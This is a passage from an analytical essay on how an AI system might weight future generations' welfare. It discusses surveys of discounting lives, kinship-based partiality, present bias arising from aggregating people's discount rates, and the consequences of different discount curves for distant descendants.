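| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 45 | 3.8% |

The implied rate falls as the delay grows, as it does in studies of money. A program that learned the five-year rate and applied it to a century would calculate that one life today was worth about 20 million lives in 100 years, whereas the median for that delay is 45.

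Responses also varied widely around the medians. About 10% of respondents preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives, and some of them mentioned a responsibility to future generations, while 47% preferred saving 100 lives today to saving 7,000 lives 100 years from now.

The shorter delays don't isolate concern for descendants, because the respondent could be among those saved in 5 or 25 years. Graham, Bland and colleagues note in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (2017) that questions running from now to a century ahead can confuse preferences about one's own lifetime with preferences between generations. In Cropper and colleagues' national survey, 40% of respondents said they had considered the effects on themselves or their families, but they weren't significantly more likely than others to choose the present programme.

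### The same question in other words

In 2003, Shane Frederick tested whether such results depend on how researchers ask the question. He gave different versions to 401 people, and Lloyd reports several of the results.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many lives saved in 100 years would be as good as 100 lives saved this year? | Median answer 324 |
| How does a death from pollution in 100 years compare with one next year? | 64% called them equally bad |
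| Would you save 300 lives in your own generation, or 100 in each of yours, your children's and your grandchildren's? | 80% spread the lives across generations |
| Would you save 55 lives now and 105 in 25 years, or 100 now and 50 in 25 years? | 54% chose 100 now and 50 later |

For a delay of 100 years, Frederick's median respondent treated 3.2 later lives as equal to one today, compared with 45 in the American telephone surveys. He suspected that when people are asked to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later, they infer from the question itself that later lives should count for less. Some respondents may also have doubted that a programme would deliver what it promised after a century.

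The more egalitarian answers don't show that people are neutral between generations, either. Both options in the third question save 300 lives, so someone who only counted lives would have no preference. The 80% may have wanted every generation to get something. Lloyd similarly points out that the 64% could think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. He thinks Frederick's results overall support the claim that most people discount. Anyone who chose the earlier lives in the last question saved ten fewer lives in total. If they were adding up weighted lives, they gave a life in 25 years less than 45/55, or about 0.82, of the weight of a life today. But if most people gave such a life a sixth of the weight, as Cropper and colleagues' median implies, one would expect more than 54% to choose the earlier lives.

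Graham and colleagues studied a much larger sample, analysing nearly 10,000 answers from 2013 to 2015 to a British government survey that interviews randomly selected adults face to face. Respondents chose between three health policies, each saving 6 million lives. Policy A would save 3 million in "your generation", 2 million in "your children's generation" and 1 million in "your grandchildren's generation". Policy B would save none, 3 million and 3 million. Policy C would save 2 million in each generation in one version of the question, and 1, 2 and 3 million in the other. A parallel question replaced lives with disastrous floods.

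| Question | A: most for own generation | B: nothing for own generation | C | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, C equal | 13% | 26% | 54% | 8% |
| Lives, C rising | 23% | 22% | 51% | 5% |
| Floods, C equal | 29% | 26% | 40% | 6% |
| Floods, C rising | 32% | 21% | 40% | 8% |

Only a minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation, which is hard to reconcile with the steep discounting in the American surveys. The question about floods drew more support for policy A, perhaps partly because Graham and colleagues asked it during and after a winter of severe flooding.

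Some of the support for later generations may come from the format, though. Policy C kept almost the same share when it changed from equal benefits to rising ones. In both versions it was the compromise between doing most for one's own generation and doing nothing for it, and people often pick a middle option. The wording also mentions the respondent's children and grandchildren, the later people she is most likely to care about, rather than strangers in the year 2400.

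People were less generous to later generations in a task with finer choices. Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, had participants divide resources between people alive at different times. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024), participants gave most to the current generation and rapidly shrinking amounts to each later one. But dividing resources differs from saving lives, because someone who expects her great-grandchildren to be rich can leave them less without caring less about them.

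A program that estimated w from one of these questionnaires would get a definite number, but a different wording would have produced a different number. Many people may have no settled view about later generations until somebody asks. That makes it more important to know why they answer as they do.

### Ties to family and contemporaries

Someone may give later people less weight because she feels closer to people alive now, and may endorse this on reflection. Many philosophers think this view is mistaken. Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time makes her neither more deserving nor more needy, so it can't reduce what others owe her. *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (Mogensen 2022) examines a reply based on partiality. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. His reasons come from his relationship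 with her, so a stranger wouldn't share them.

A view called discounting for kinship holds that people may favour their children, favour their grandchildren somewhat less, and so on as family ties weaken. Kinship here means whatever makes family ties matter, which need not be biological. Time is only a rough measure of how distant a relationship is.

Derek Parfit had already pointed out a limit to this kind of discounting. We owe some concern even to strangers, and kinship adds to it, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger does today.

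Suppose a woman gives a stranger's welfare a weight of 1 and her child's a weight of 10, and that the extra 9 halves with each generation. Her descendants' weights are then

1 + 9 × (1/2)^n

where n is 0 for her child, 1 for her grandchild and so on. The weights run 10, 5.5, 3.25 and 2.1, and after ten generations they are barely above 1. If she discounted at a constant rate instead, the whole weight would halve each time, giving 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63. Her great-great-great-grandchild would count for less than a stranger.

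In a talk on the same argument, Mogensen (2019) applied this limit to a discount rate of 1.5% a year, which the economist William Nordhaus has used to assess climate policy. Over 500 years, that rate reduces a descendant's weight by a factor of 1,710. The reduction would be justified only for someone who cared more about one living relative than about 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive loyalty to one's clan.

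Kinship also gives a person no reason to favour people who live sooner over people who live later if she is related to neither. Mogensen's example is a citizen of a rich country who can either pay for development projects that help poor people abroad now or reduce emissions that will harm poor people abroad later. She may be related to neither group. So if a program learns from a user's gifts and will that she favours her children over her great-grandchildren, that does not justify applying the same discount to a malaria programme. The program would need at least two weights, one for people she has ties to and another for everyone else.

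Mogensen suggests that this limit matters less when humanity acts together. He imagines two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, who can save two of three drowning people, but only if they cooperate. The three are Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's son and a stranger. Neither mother alone has a special reason to save the other's son, but together they have most reason to save both sons. Similarly, the world's present population might together have a special reason to care about the next generation, who are collectively our children.

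This idea needs an account of how a group can have reasons that none of its members has, and Mogensen leaves that question open in the talk. The idea also seems to do little for comparisons within the far future. If collective ties fade as the weights above do, people born 16 and 20 generations from now would both count almost exactly as strangers. And an assistant that works for one person can't simply act on the loyalties of humanity as a whole.

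The surveys contain some signs that parents favour their own children. In the American study, having children under 18 at home raised the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points for delays of 25 years or more, but made no significant difference over 5 or 10 years. Cropper and colleagues think parents wanted to protect their children while they were still children. In the British study, people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely to choose the policy that saved most lives in their own generation. Parents therefore leaned towards the present in the American study and towards the future in the British one, which makes sense if they were thinking of their own children. In the American question, saving lives now would protect those children soonest, while in the British question they belonged to a later generation.

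Lloyd defends a stronger claim, that nearness in time itself always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker with two missiles, only one of which she can disarm. One will kill 5,000 people in a town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in another town in seventy years. Many people he has asked would disarm the missile that fires first. Unlike kinship, this principle gives strangers who are nearer in time priority over those who are further away.

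Lloyd argues that sharing responsibility for future events creates a special obligation, as friendship does. People share this responsibility when they can still influence the same events. Someone in the bunker today and a resident of the first town in five days' time can affect almost the same future events. Many of those events will be over by the time the second missile fires, so its victims share less responsibility with the person in the bunker.

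I find the comparison with friendship weak, because two people can have the same future ahead of them without having any relationship. Lloyd has no general definition of how much two such futures overlap. The bunker case may also appeal to people partly because they doubt the facts, since somebody else might disarm the missile or evacuate the town within seventy years. A better test would be to tell people that nobody else can help and that both outcomes are certain, then see whether they still choose the smaller town.

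Even Lloyd thinks the duty to save people can weaken with time only down to some minimum, because he thinks no delay could justify saving one person today over a billion later. A discount function with such a minimum produces preference reversals. Suppose the weight at a delay of t years is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^t, and the choice is between saving 5,000 people on some date and 6,000 people ten years later.

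| When she decides | Weighted value of saving 5,000 | Weighted value of saving 6,000 ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years before the earlier date | 2,502 | 3,001 |
| On the earlier date | 5,000 | 4,046 |

She plans to save the larger group, then changes her mind when the earlier date arrives. This looks just like present bias, and Lloyd accepts that she would have some moral reason to bind herself in advance. Mogensen argues that such changes are reasonable for a society, because its later members are different people with different loyalties. A program that treated every reversal as evidence of weak self-control would misread someone who holds such a view. To distinguish that view from weak self-control, it would have to ask her why she changed her mind.

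### Failures of imagination and of scale

Economists have long suspected that discounting rests on a mistake. Lloyd quotes Arthur Pigou, who wrote that a person who discounts her own future has a "defective" telescopic faculty. He also quotes Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 blamed pure time preference on "the weakness of the imagination". Lloyd lists Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit's 1992 paper among the many philosophical works that reject discounting other people's welfare merely because of when it occurs. Gregory Kavka asked why it should matter when someone lives, since where she lives has no bearing on whether she deserves help.

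Experiments give some support to Pigou's diagnosis for a person's own life. Lloyd cites work by Kassam and colleagues in which people often imagined a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same event now. But he doubts that this explains neglect of other people, because nobody forms a vivid picture of 5,000 strangers, whether they live now or seventy years from now. He adds that many people still want to save the first town even when the two are described as nearly identical.

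This seems right about two groups of strangers, but most real decisions aren't like that. A voter who weighs a cheaper electricity bill against floods in 2120 can picture the bill clearly. If poor imagination causes her neglect, a detailed account of the floods should change her choice, and an equally detailed account of the bill shouldn't cancel the effect. She would also have to accept the new choice later, after the images had faded. Otherwise, the program may only have found a way to manipulate her.

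Scope insensitivity is a different mistake, that of responding too little to the size of a number, for instance by caring hardly more about 7,000 deaths than about 100. The large minorities in the American surveys who kept choosing the present programme may be examples. Even when the alternative was saving 4,000 people in 25 years, 38% preferred to save 100 people now. Fewer people chose the present programme as the number of later lives rose, so respondents as a group did pay attention to the numbers. But many individuals seem to have ignored the numbers entirely or stopped responding to increases beyond some point.

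The same surveys provide a useful check, because Cropper and colleagues also asked about saving people of different ages at the same time. About 40% of respondents chose to save 200 people aged 20 rather than 6,000 people aged 60, and the result was the same when the younger group was aged 40. So a similar share of people rejected a 30-to-1 ratio even when the choice involved no delay.

This suggests that some of the extreme discount rates come from how people handle large numbers and have little to do with time. It doesn't prove that these people made a mistake. A respondent could believe on principle that the young should come first, or that a government must deal with today's emergencies before tomorrow's. To find out, an interviewer could ask her to choose between 100 and 7,000 strangers who are all alive now and the same age. If she treats those two groups as nearly equal, her difficulty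 is with large numbers.

A program can also check a person's choices against her own principles. Suppose she says that every generation matters equally, then chooses to save 100 people today instead of 7,000 in a century. The program could show her both answers and let her decide which to change. If she changes the choice, it was a mistake by her own standard. If she changes the principle, the program has learned that she does care more about people alive today. If she sees no conflict, she may have a factual belief that is missing from the program's data.

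### When choices carry no evidence

Cropper and colleagues asked people in the Washington area who always chose to save lives now rather than in the future to explain why. About 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds like pure time preference. But 31% said technological progress would make it possible to save people in the future, and 15% said the future is uncertain. Nearly half therefore gave a reason that is compatible with caring just as much about people in the future.

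Beliefs of this kind can explain the medians by themselves. Suppose someone gives all lives equal weight, but thinks there is a five-in-six chance that a programme to save lives in 25 years will fail or prove unnecessary. On average, only one in six of the lives it is meant to save will depend on it, so she needs six later lives to match one today, which is the median answer for 25 years. To reach the median of 45 lives for 100 years, she would have to put that chance at about 98%. She would then be very pessimistic about the programme or very optimistic about medicine, but she would still be giving future lives equal weight.

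Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran six experiments with 5,095 Americans for *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*. They found that distance in generations and doubt about whether an action will work can together make people value one life today more than ten later. They recommend making people more certain that actions to help future generations will succeed. If neglect disappears once people believe that an action will work, it came from their doubts, but any neglect that remains needs another explanation.

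Everyday choices reveal even less than survey answers, because one person can rarely do much for people a century away. Suppose an action costs her c units of welfare and would bring later people e units if it made a difference, and that with probability p it makes none, because it fails or because others solve the problem anyway. She should act only if

w(1 − p)e > c

so a refusal shows only that w is below c/((1 − p)e). If the action costs 10, could bring 30 and has an 80% chance of making no difference, this limit is 10/6, or about 1.7. She could care about later people more than about herself and still refuse. A log of thousands of such refusals, from flights she took to donations she didn't make, would leave her w almost as uncertain as before.

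On this reading, people should behave differently when they have real influence over the future, and when they know that nobody else will act. The British survey fits this to some extent. Respondents could do little for their grandchildren's generation on their own, but they were choosing for a government that could do more, and most did not choose the policy that favoured their own generation. However, they gave up nothing by picking an option on a showcard. A stronger test would be whether people give up their own money or time for a later group when the transfer is certain and no one else can make it.

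Researchers could also vary the date and the recipient separately. The registered design of *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity* includes tasks in which people divide money between a college junior and a college senior at the same time. In other tasks, they divide money and work between sooner and later dates across two generations. Someone who favours one group even when both receive the money at the same time is partial to that group, and a program shouldn't record this as impatience.

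Until a program has such evidence, its estimate of w will come mostly from its designers' initial assumptions. If they start w at zero because the user has never made a sacrifice for posterity, they are assuming that the user doesn't care about descendants, when the user has lacked the opportunity to show it.

The program can instead leave w uncertain and ask her only when the answer would change its advice. Suppose she is choosing a pension fund, and one option would reduce her welfare by 2 units but raise later people's by 40. By her own values, that fund is the better choice if w is above 0.05. If the program's other evidence puts w between 0.1 and 1, it can recommend the fund without asking her. If the fund would reduce her welfare by 20 units, the threshold rises to 0.5, and the program should ask her in more than one wording before advising her.

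## Does combining many people's preferences decide how much the future counts?

A pension adviser with one client can work from that client's preferences, but a system that plans a city's flood defences serves residents who discount the future at different rates. The city can build only one set of defences, so the system needs a single set of weights on future years. There is more than one way to combine the residents' weights.

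### Two consistent people, one inconsistent group

Suppose the city has two residents, Grace, whose yearly discount factor is 0.99, and Frank, whose factor is 0.90. Neither has present bias, so neither ever reverses a plan. If the system gives them an equal say, its weight on welfare t years from now is

W(t) = ½ × 0.99^t + ½ × 0.90^t

| Years from now | Grace's weight | Frank's weight | Average | Fall in the average over the next year |
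|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.627 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.122 | 0.470 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.005 | 0.305 | 1.1% |

The average falls quickly at first because Frank's weight does. After fifty years his weight is almost zero, so the average falls at nearly Grace's rate.

Suppose the city can choose between 100 units of welfare in a given year and 105 units a year later. Grace always prefers to wait, and Frank never does. When the earlier date is fifty years away, the city prefers to wait, because it values the 105 units as much as about 103.9 units at the earlier date. When the 100 units are available immediately, it values the 105 at only 99.2, so it takes the 100. An observer who saw only the city's decisions would conclude that it was present-biased.

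Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if people value each year's outcome alike but discount it at different constant rates, adding up their welfare produces present bias. This holds for any weighted sum that gives some weight to at least two people with different discount factors. If the discount factors δ in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of δ^t is exactly 1/(1+t), the hyperbolic curve with k = 1.

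An analyst who fits one discount function to many people's choices can therefore find present bias in a population that has none. This is a risk for any system that pools its users' clicks or ratings. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on value alignment often combines people's preferences without treating this as a choice. A developer needs records for each user to check whether individuals reverse their own plans, because pooled data can't show this.

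"An equal say" also has more than one meaning. In the table, a unit of welfare this year counts equally for both residents. Another method scales each person's weights to the same total over all years. Grace's weights add up to 100 and Frank's to 10, so this method gives Frank ten times her influence over the present year. The group's weight on welfare fifty years away drops from 0.31 to 0.06, although neither resident has become less patient.

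### Why a compromise rate fails

One remedy is to apply a single rate between Grace's and Frank's to every year. Suppose the system uses an annual discount factor of 0.945, and a project would add 892 units of welfare this year, remove 1,890 next year and add 1,000 the year after.

| Discount factor | Value of the project |
|---|---|
| Grace, 0.99 | 892 − 1,871.1 + 980.1 = +1.0 |
| Frank, 0.90 | 892 − 1,701 + 810 = +1.0 |
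| Compromise, 0.945 | 892 − 1,786.1 + 893.0 = −1.0 |

Both residents want the project, and the system turns it down on their behalf.

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem shows that no other formula avoids this. They assume that everyone judges the same stream of outcomes, that each person discounts exponentially, and that the group's ranking of streams comes from a smooth function. They also require the group to prefer one stream to another whenever everyone does, and to be time-consistent. They define time consistency to mean that the group's ranking of two streams doesn't change when both move to a later date, and doesn't depend on periods in which the two are identical. Under these conditions, the group's discount factor must equal one member's. If no two members have the same factor, the group's preferences are that member's alone.

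The theorem needs more than two periods. With only this year and next year, a compromise factor would satisfy both requirements, because there would be no middle year to take welfare from. The theorem also doesn't identify which member's preferences will govern, and different groups could follow the preferences of different kinds of people.

Majority voting can produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the city can keep its present plan or adopt one of two changes. Plan B adds 1 unit of benefit this year, takes away 6 next year and adds 6 the year after. Plan C adds 2, takes away 6 and adds 3. Two of the three voters prefer B to the present plan, two prefer C to B, and two prefer the present plan to C.

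| Voter's discount factor | Present plan | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Plan B beats the present plan by two votes to one, plan C beats plan B, and the present plan beats plan C. If the city votes on two plans and then votes between the winner and the third, the plan introduced last will win. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles exist for any group of three or more in which no majority shares a discount factor, provided that the voters agree on how good each outcome is in the year it happens and can choose among enough different plans.

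People who choose for others seem to accept the inconsistency, or at least not notice it. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) had participants act as planners for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the planners were present-biased and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. The experimenters set each member's patience through the payment for tokens that stood for different periods, so the results don't depend on the planners' own impatience. About a third of the planners acted as if they only added up the members' payoffs, and the rest also disliked unequal payoffs.

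### What "correcting" a group does

The long-run criterion affects a group quite differently from a person. Suppose 30% of a population care only about the present year, while the other 70% discount by a factor of 0.99 a year. The average weight is 1 now and 0.7 × 0.99^t in each later year t. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.99, so a system could easily mistake it for ordinary present bias. Setting β to 1, as the long-run criterion does, leaves 0.99^t, which is the view of the 70% alone.

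When the criterion overrides Carol's preference on the day of her workout, it at least follows a plan she made. Nobody in this population has broken a plan, and the correction excludes three people in ten because they disagree with the others. The same happens to Frank in his and Grace's city if the system adopts the group's long-run rate, since that rate approaches Grace's.

There may be good reasons to use Grace's rate. Frank might be wrong to care so little about the city in fifty years' time. But that is an argument about Frank's values, and the group's inconsistency doesn't support it, because using Frank's rate for everyone would remove the inconsistency just as well.

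Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, offer a way for a group to keep its plans without a dictator. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's result combines two separable properties. The first is keeping to a plan as time passes, and the second, called time invariance, is judging the future by the same rule in every year. A group can keep its plans if it gives up time invariance. Grace and Frank's city could fix its weights for each calendar year at the start and never recalculate them. In year 50 it would still wait for the 105 units, as planned.

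Reproducing the original plan in year 50 disadvantages Frank. The system has to give Grace's preferences about 117 times the influence of his, even though both would be living in that year and would care fully about it. Millner and Heal point out that people's own choices can't show which of the two properties a group should give up, because an exponential discounter has both.

### Counting later selves

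Frank in year 50 has reason to complain that the system consulted only his younger self. Caplin and Leahy (2004) take such complaints seriously in *The Social Discount Rate*. Economists commonly base the discount rate for public projects on market interest rates because they think this respects people's preferences. Caplin and Leahy say this practice "rests on faith, not on logic". Market rates reflect people's current preferences, and a planner who also respects the preferences of their later selves will generally be more patient than people are now.

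A simple case shows why. The twenty-year-old from the discussion of temporal neutrality gives her welfare at sixty-five a weight of 0.16. At sixty-five she will give that welfare a weight of 1, and she will give her youth some weight m. If a planner adds the two viewpoints together, youth counts for 1 + m and old age for 0.16 + 1. The planner's weight on old age, relative to youth, is therefore

1.16 / (1 + m)

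| How much she cares at 65 about her youth (m) | Planner's relative weight on old age |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 |
| 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 6.25 | 0.16 |

The planner is as impatient as the twenty-year-old only in the last row, where the older woman cares over six times as much about her youth as about her present. For any smaller m, the planner is more patient. This is true even if the two selves get unequal weight, though the weights affect how much more patient the planner is.

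Nothing she buys at sixty-five can reveal m, because no purchase can improve her youth. Market data are therefore compatible with every row of the table, and an economist who takes the market rate as her settled view is assuming that the last row is correct.

A critic can answer that she is one person who has already given her old age a weight of 0.16, so counting her older self separately counts that stage of her life twice. This objection has some force for a single life, but less for people who aren't alive yet, because they are separate people whether or not one person's younger and older selves are.

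### Counting every generation

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, extend the idea to a population whose members disagree. In their model, each generation lives for one period. Each person cares about her own generation's consumption and, discounted by some function, the consumption of later generations, but not about the past. The discount factor here measures concern for later people, so it is closer to w than to a person's patience in her own life. Children inherit their parents' tastes and degree of concern.

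Feng and Ke place three requirements on the planner. She must discount exponentially, give positive weight to every person in every generation, and prefer one plan to another whenever every living and future person does. They call the last requirement intergenerational Pareto.

For a finite number of generations, and people who all discount exponentially, the results are:

- If everyone has the same tastes, the planner can meet all three requirements if and only if her discount factor is above the lowest one in the population.
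- If tastes differ enough that no person's utility function is a weighted sum of the others', her factor must be above the highest one. Here the planner's own utility function is an average of everyone's, with positive weights.

Feng and Ke expect the second case to be the usual one. If the members are present-biased, the same cutoffs apply to their long-run discount factors, but a planner whose discount factor is below the cutoff is certain to violate intergenerational Pareto only if the future is long enough.

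To see where the second result comes from, suppose Grace's family cares only about parks and Frank's only about roads. Grace gives the next generation's parks a weight of 0.8, and Frank gives its roads 0.4. The planner gives each of them half the say in the present generation and wants to discount by a factor D. Next generation's parks must then have a weight of ½D. Grace's own concern supplies ½ × 0.8 of this, and her child's preferences must supply the rest. The same goes for Frank's family, so

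weight on Grace's child = ½(D − 0.8)
weight on Frank's child = ½(D − 0.4)

If D is 0.9, Grace's child gets a weight of 0.05 and Frank's child gets 0.25, because Frank does less on his child's behalf. If D is 0.6, the weight on Grace's child is −0.1, so the planner would have to treat that child's support for a plan as a reason against it. Both weights are positive only if D is above 0.8, Grace's factor.

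Jackson and Yariv's theorem doesn't apply here because the group also includes later generations. Each later generation gives its own period full weight, which offsets the decline in weight that comes from averaging only the people alive now.

Feng and Ke conclude that a near-zero discount rate is justifiable, but their theorem only sets a minimum for the planner's discount factor, which depends on the most patient people. One person with unusual tastes and great concern for posterity could raise it. In the American telephone surveys, about a tenth of respondents preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. If some of them have a factor above 1, a planner in the finite model would have to give later generations more weight than the living. Shared tastes moderate this effect. When several people want the same things, only the least patient of them affects the minimum, and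 the planner's factor must exceed the highest of these group minimums. With an infinite future, the most patient person sets the minimum even when tastes are shared.

Breaking the rule may also be less serious than it sounds. For at least one pair of plans, a planner below the cutoff will choose the one that everyone in every generation likes less, but a city may never face such a pair.

Feng and Ke note that, under the premise about unanimity, the planner may refuse even when everyone now alive wants to sacrifice the environment for their own consumption, because later people would object. Some economists reject this. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 considered it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. On Marglin's view, later people count only as much as the living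 choose to count them.

That position can lead to bleak results. In *Inequality and Social Discounting*, Farhi and Werning (2007) study families in which parents care about their descendants but the planner can't observe people's changing needs. If the planner counts only the first generation's welfare, the efficient plan lets inequality grow without limit and drives everyone's consumption towards zero, even though that welfare includes concern for descendants. Marglin could reply that a real electorate would change the plan long before then, but an automated system that kept to its founders' preferences might not.

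### Choices that designers can't avoid

Some proposals for AI systems aim to keep designers out of this dispute by having the system follow society's values. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which a very capable system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. Baum argues that no such system can be neutral, because society has no single set of values. Designers must first decide whose values count (standing), how the system finds out what those values are (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation).

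His example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Faster driving saves them time but uses more energy, and one study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13% with the car's programming. A car that learns only from passengers gives no standing to anyone else affected by its pollution, including people who will live later. The designers decided who had standing when they chose the training data, even if they never meant to exclude anyone.

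How preferences are measured matters as much. Baum points to the 41 studies of time preference that Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue collected, in which estimated discount rates ran from −6% to infinity. A rate of −6% gives later outcomes more weight than present ones, while an infinite rate gives later outcomes no weight. A passenger who cares about the environment but drives fast would also show the car one preference through her driving and state another on a questionnaire.

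The system can't settle these matters by asking people, since somebody must first decide whom to ask and how to count the answers. Baum compares this to the question of who gets to vote on who gets to vote. Women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Future people depend even more on a decision made without them, because they can't campaign to be included.

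Giving future people standing doesn't settle how much influence they have, either. If everyone had an equal say and a hundred future generations were each as large as the present one, the living would have about 1% of the total say. Feng and Ke's planner also gives every future person some weight, but in the example with parks and roads, Grace's child gets a tenth as much as Grace.

### People whose preferences don't exist yet

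Nobody can survey future people or observe their choices. Baum thinks the only option may be measurement by proxy, in which someone alive today tries to describe what future people would want. Choosing the proxies then requires the same three decisions as before. Feng and Ke's assumption that children inherit their parents' preferences is such a proxy. They say the assumption can be relaxed, but a planner would still need some forecast of future people's tastes to weigh parks against roads.

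Not knowing those tastes weakens some conclusions more than others. The planners in Caplin and Leahy and in Feng and Ke are more patient than the present generation because people will care about their own lives when they are living them, which is a safe prediction about almost any population. The exact cutoff is much less certain because it depends on how much tastes differ and on who turns out to care most about future generations.

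Combining preferences is harder when the system influences what people come to want. Suppose it can build a city around parks or around roads, and children come to prefer whichever they grow up with. If the system gives every future person a vote, it can predict that they will unanimously favour whichever plan it builds, so the vote gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

Someone could also exploit this influence on purpose. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could change a society's values to change the values that AI systems learn from it. They could even change who belongs to the society, for example through fertility policy. Armstrong's suggestion of learning from a period the system couldn't influence doesn't help here, because future people have no such period.

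A partial safeguard is to compare the plans from the viewpoint of each population they might produce. If people raised among parks and people raised among roads would both want the city protected from floods, the system can count that as a preference of later people that it did not create. The choice between parks and roads fails this test, so the designers or the living public would have to decide it on other grounds.

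## What would each choice mean for future generations?

A flood-planning system needs weights for future people, who can't be consulted. The easiest way to get them is to reuse a discount function the system has already learned. Suppose a woman's decisions about her own life imply a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.96 a year. The designers could copy both numbers, or set β to 1 and keep δ. They could also describe her with a hyperbola that gives next year the same weight as δ does (k = 1/24 per year), or ignore her impatience and weight all times equally (temporal neutrality). The table shows how much a unit of welfare counts at three points in the future under each policy.

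| Policy | 1 year | 100 years | 500 years | Units in year 500 that match one today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy β and δ | 0.67 | 0.012 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion |
| Remove β, keep δ | 0.96 | 0.017 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 730 million |
| Hyperbola, k = 1/24 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.046 | 22 |
| Neutrality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing present bias hardly helps distant people. It multiplies the weight of every later year by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which has the same effect as moving each year about nine years closer. That matters to someone saving for retirement but makes almost no difference to someone born four centuries from now. Nearly all the discounting of distant people comes from δ, because it applies again every year. Even with β removed, the combined welfare of everyone who lives after year 100, however far in the future, counts for about as much as five months of the present population's welfare, assuming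 that the population stays the same size.

A small error in δ therefore matters far more than the entire effect of β. If the woman's true δ is 0.97, year 500 should get about 180 times the weight shown in the second row.

### Consistency at the expense of descendants

The second and third rows give next year the same weight, but the hyperbola gives year 500 about 33 million times as much weight as the exponential does. Suppose a person discounts along this hyperbola, and a designer replaces it with the exponential curve that matches its first year, to stop her from reversing her plans. Her choices become consistent over time, but her descendants now get almost no weight. If a project costs 1 unit today and brings 1,000 units in 500 years, the benefit's present value to her falls from about 46 units to about a millionth of a unit.

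Even though hyperbolic discounting gives the distant future more weight, she may still do nothing for it. Suppose a seawall costs 100 units and brings 3,000 units 500 years after work begins. Building it now is worth 137.4 − 100 = 37.4 to her. Building it next year is worth 137.1 − 96 = 41.1, because a year's delay lowers the weight of the cost by 4% and hardly changes the weight of the benefit. She therefore waits, and because she faces the same figures every year, she never builds it. Her descendants would also get no seawall if she discounted exponentially.

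She could avoid this by fixing the weight of each calendar year at the start, as Millner and Heal's city could. With these figures, she would plan to build in about 88 years and would still want to build when that time came. A designer can get consistency this way without adopting the exponential curve.

### From months to centuries

A designer could not learn from any experiment on individual impatience which of the two curves to extend to year 500. At six months the exponential gives a weight of 0.9798 and the hyperbola 0.9796, and at two years they give 0.922 and 0.923. Ordinary noise in people's answers would hide such differences. The designer would then be choosing between the curves for convenience, even though the choice changes the weight given to year 500 by a factor of millions.

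The volume that contains Arrow's *Discounting, morality, and gaming* (1999) similarly warns that, for public projects, methods suited to a horizon of one generation may not suit one of 200 to 300 years. The difficulty is greater for a system that learns from one person's life. Her choices about her own welfare can't extend past her death, so the last two columns of weights contain no observations.

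A δ learned from money may not measure impatience about welfare in the first place. Economists often break the discount rate on consumption into two parts:

discount rate = ρ + θg

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose someone is neutral about time (ρ = 0), expects her consumption to grow by 2% a year, and has a θ of 2. She discounts money at 4% a year, a factor of about 0.96. A system that copied this factor into its weights on welfare would treat her as caring less about later people, when she only expects to be richer. It would also treat descendants as richer even if a flood had left them poor.

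Some public rules already come close to neutrality between generations. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the economist Kenneth Arrow observes that rules on nuclear waste require a very low chance of a leak over the next ten thousand years. Even a modest discount rate would give almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away, so the people who wrote these rules must have discounted very little, if at all.

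### How much neutrality asks of the living

Arrow quotes the economist Roy Harrod, who called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Arrow agrees that treating all generations alike seems right, but he rejects it because of what people would have to give up.

He takes the argument from another economist, Tjalling Koopmans. In the example, goods perish at once, so nobody can save, until one generation gets a single chance to invest. For each unit it gives up, every later generation gains a small amount, for ever. Under neutrality, those gains add up without limit while the loss is finite, so the generation should give up more, however much it has already given up.

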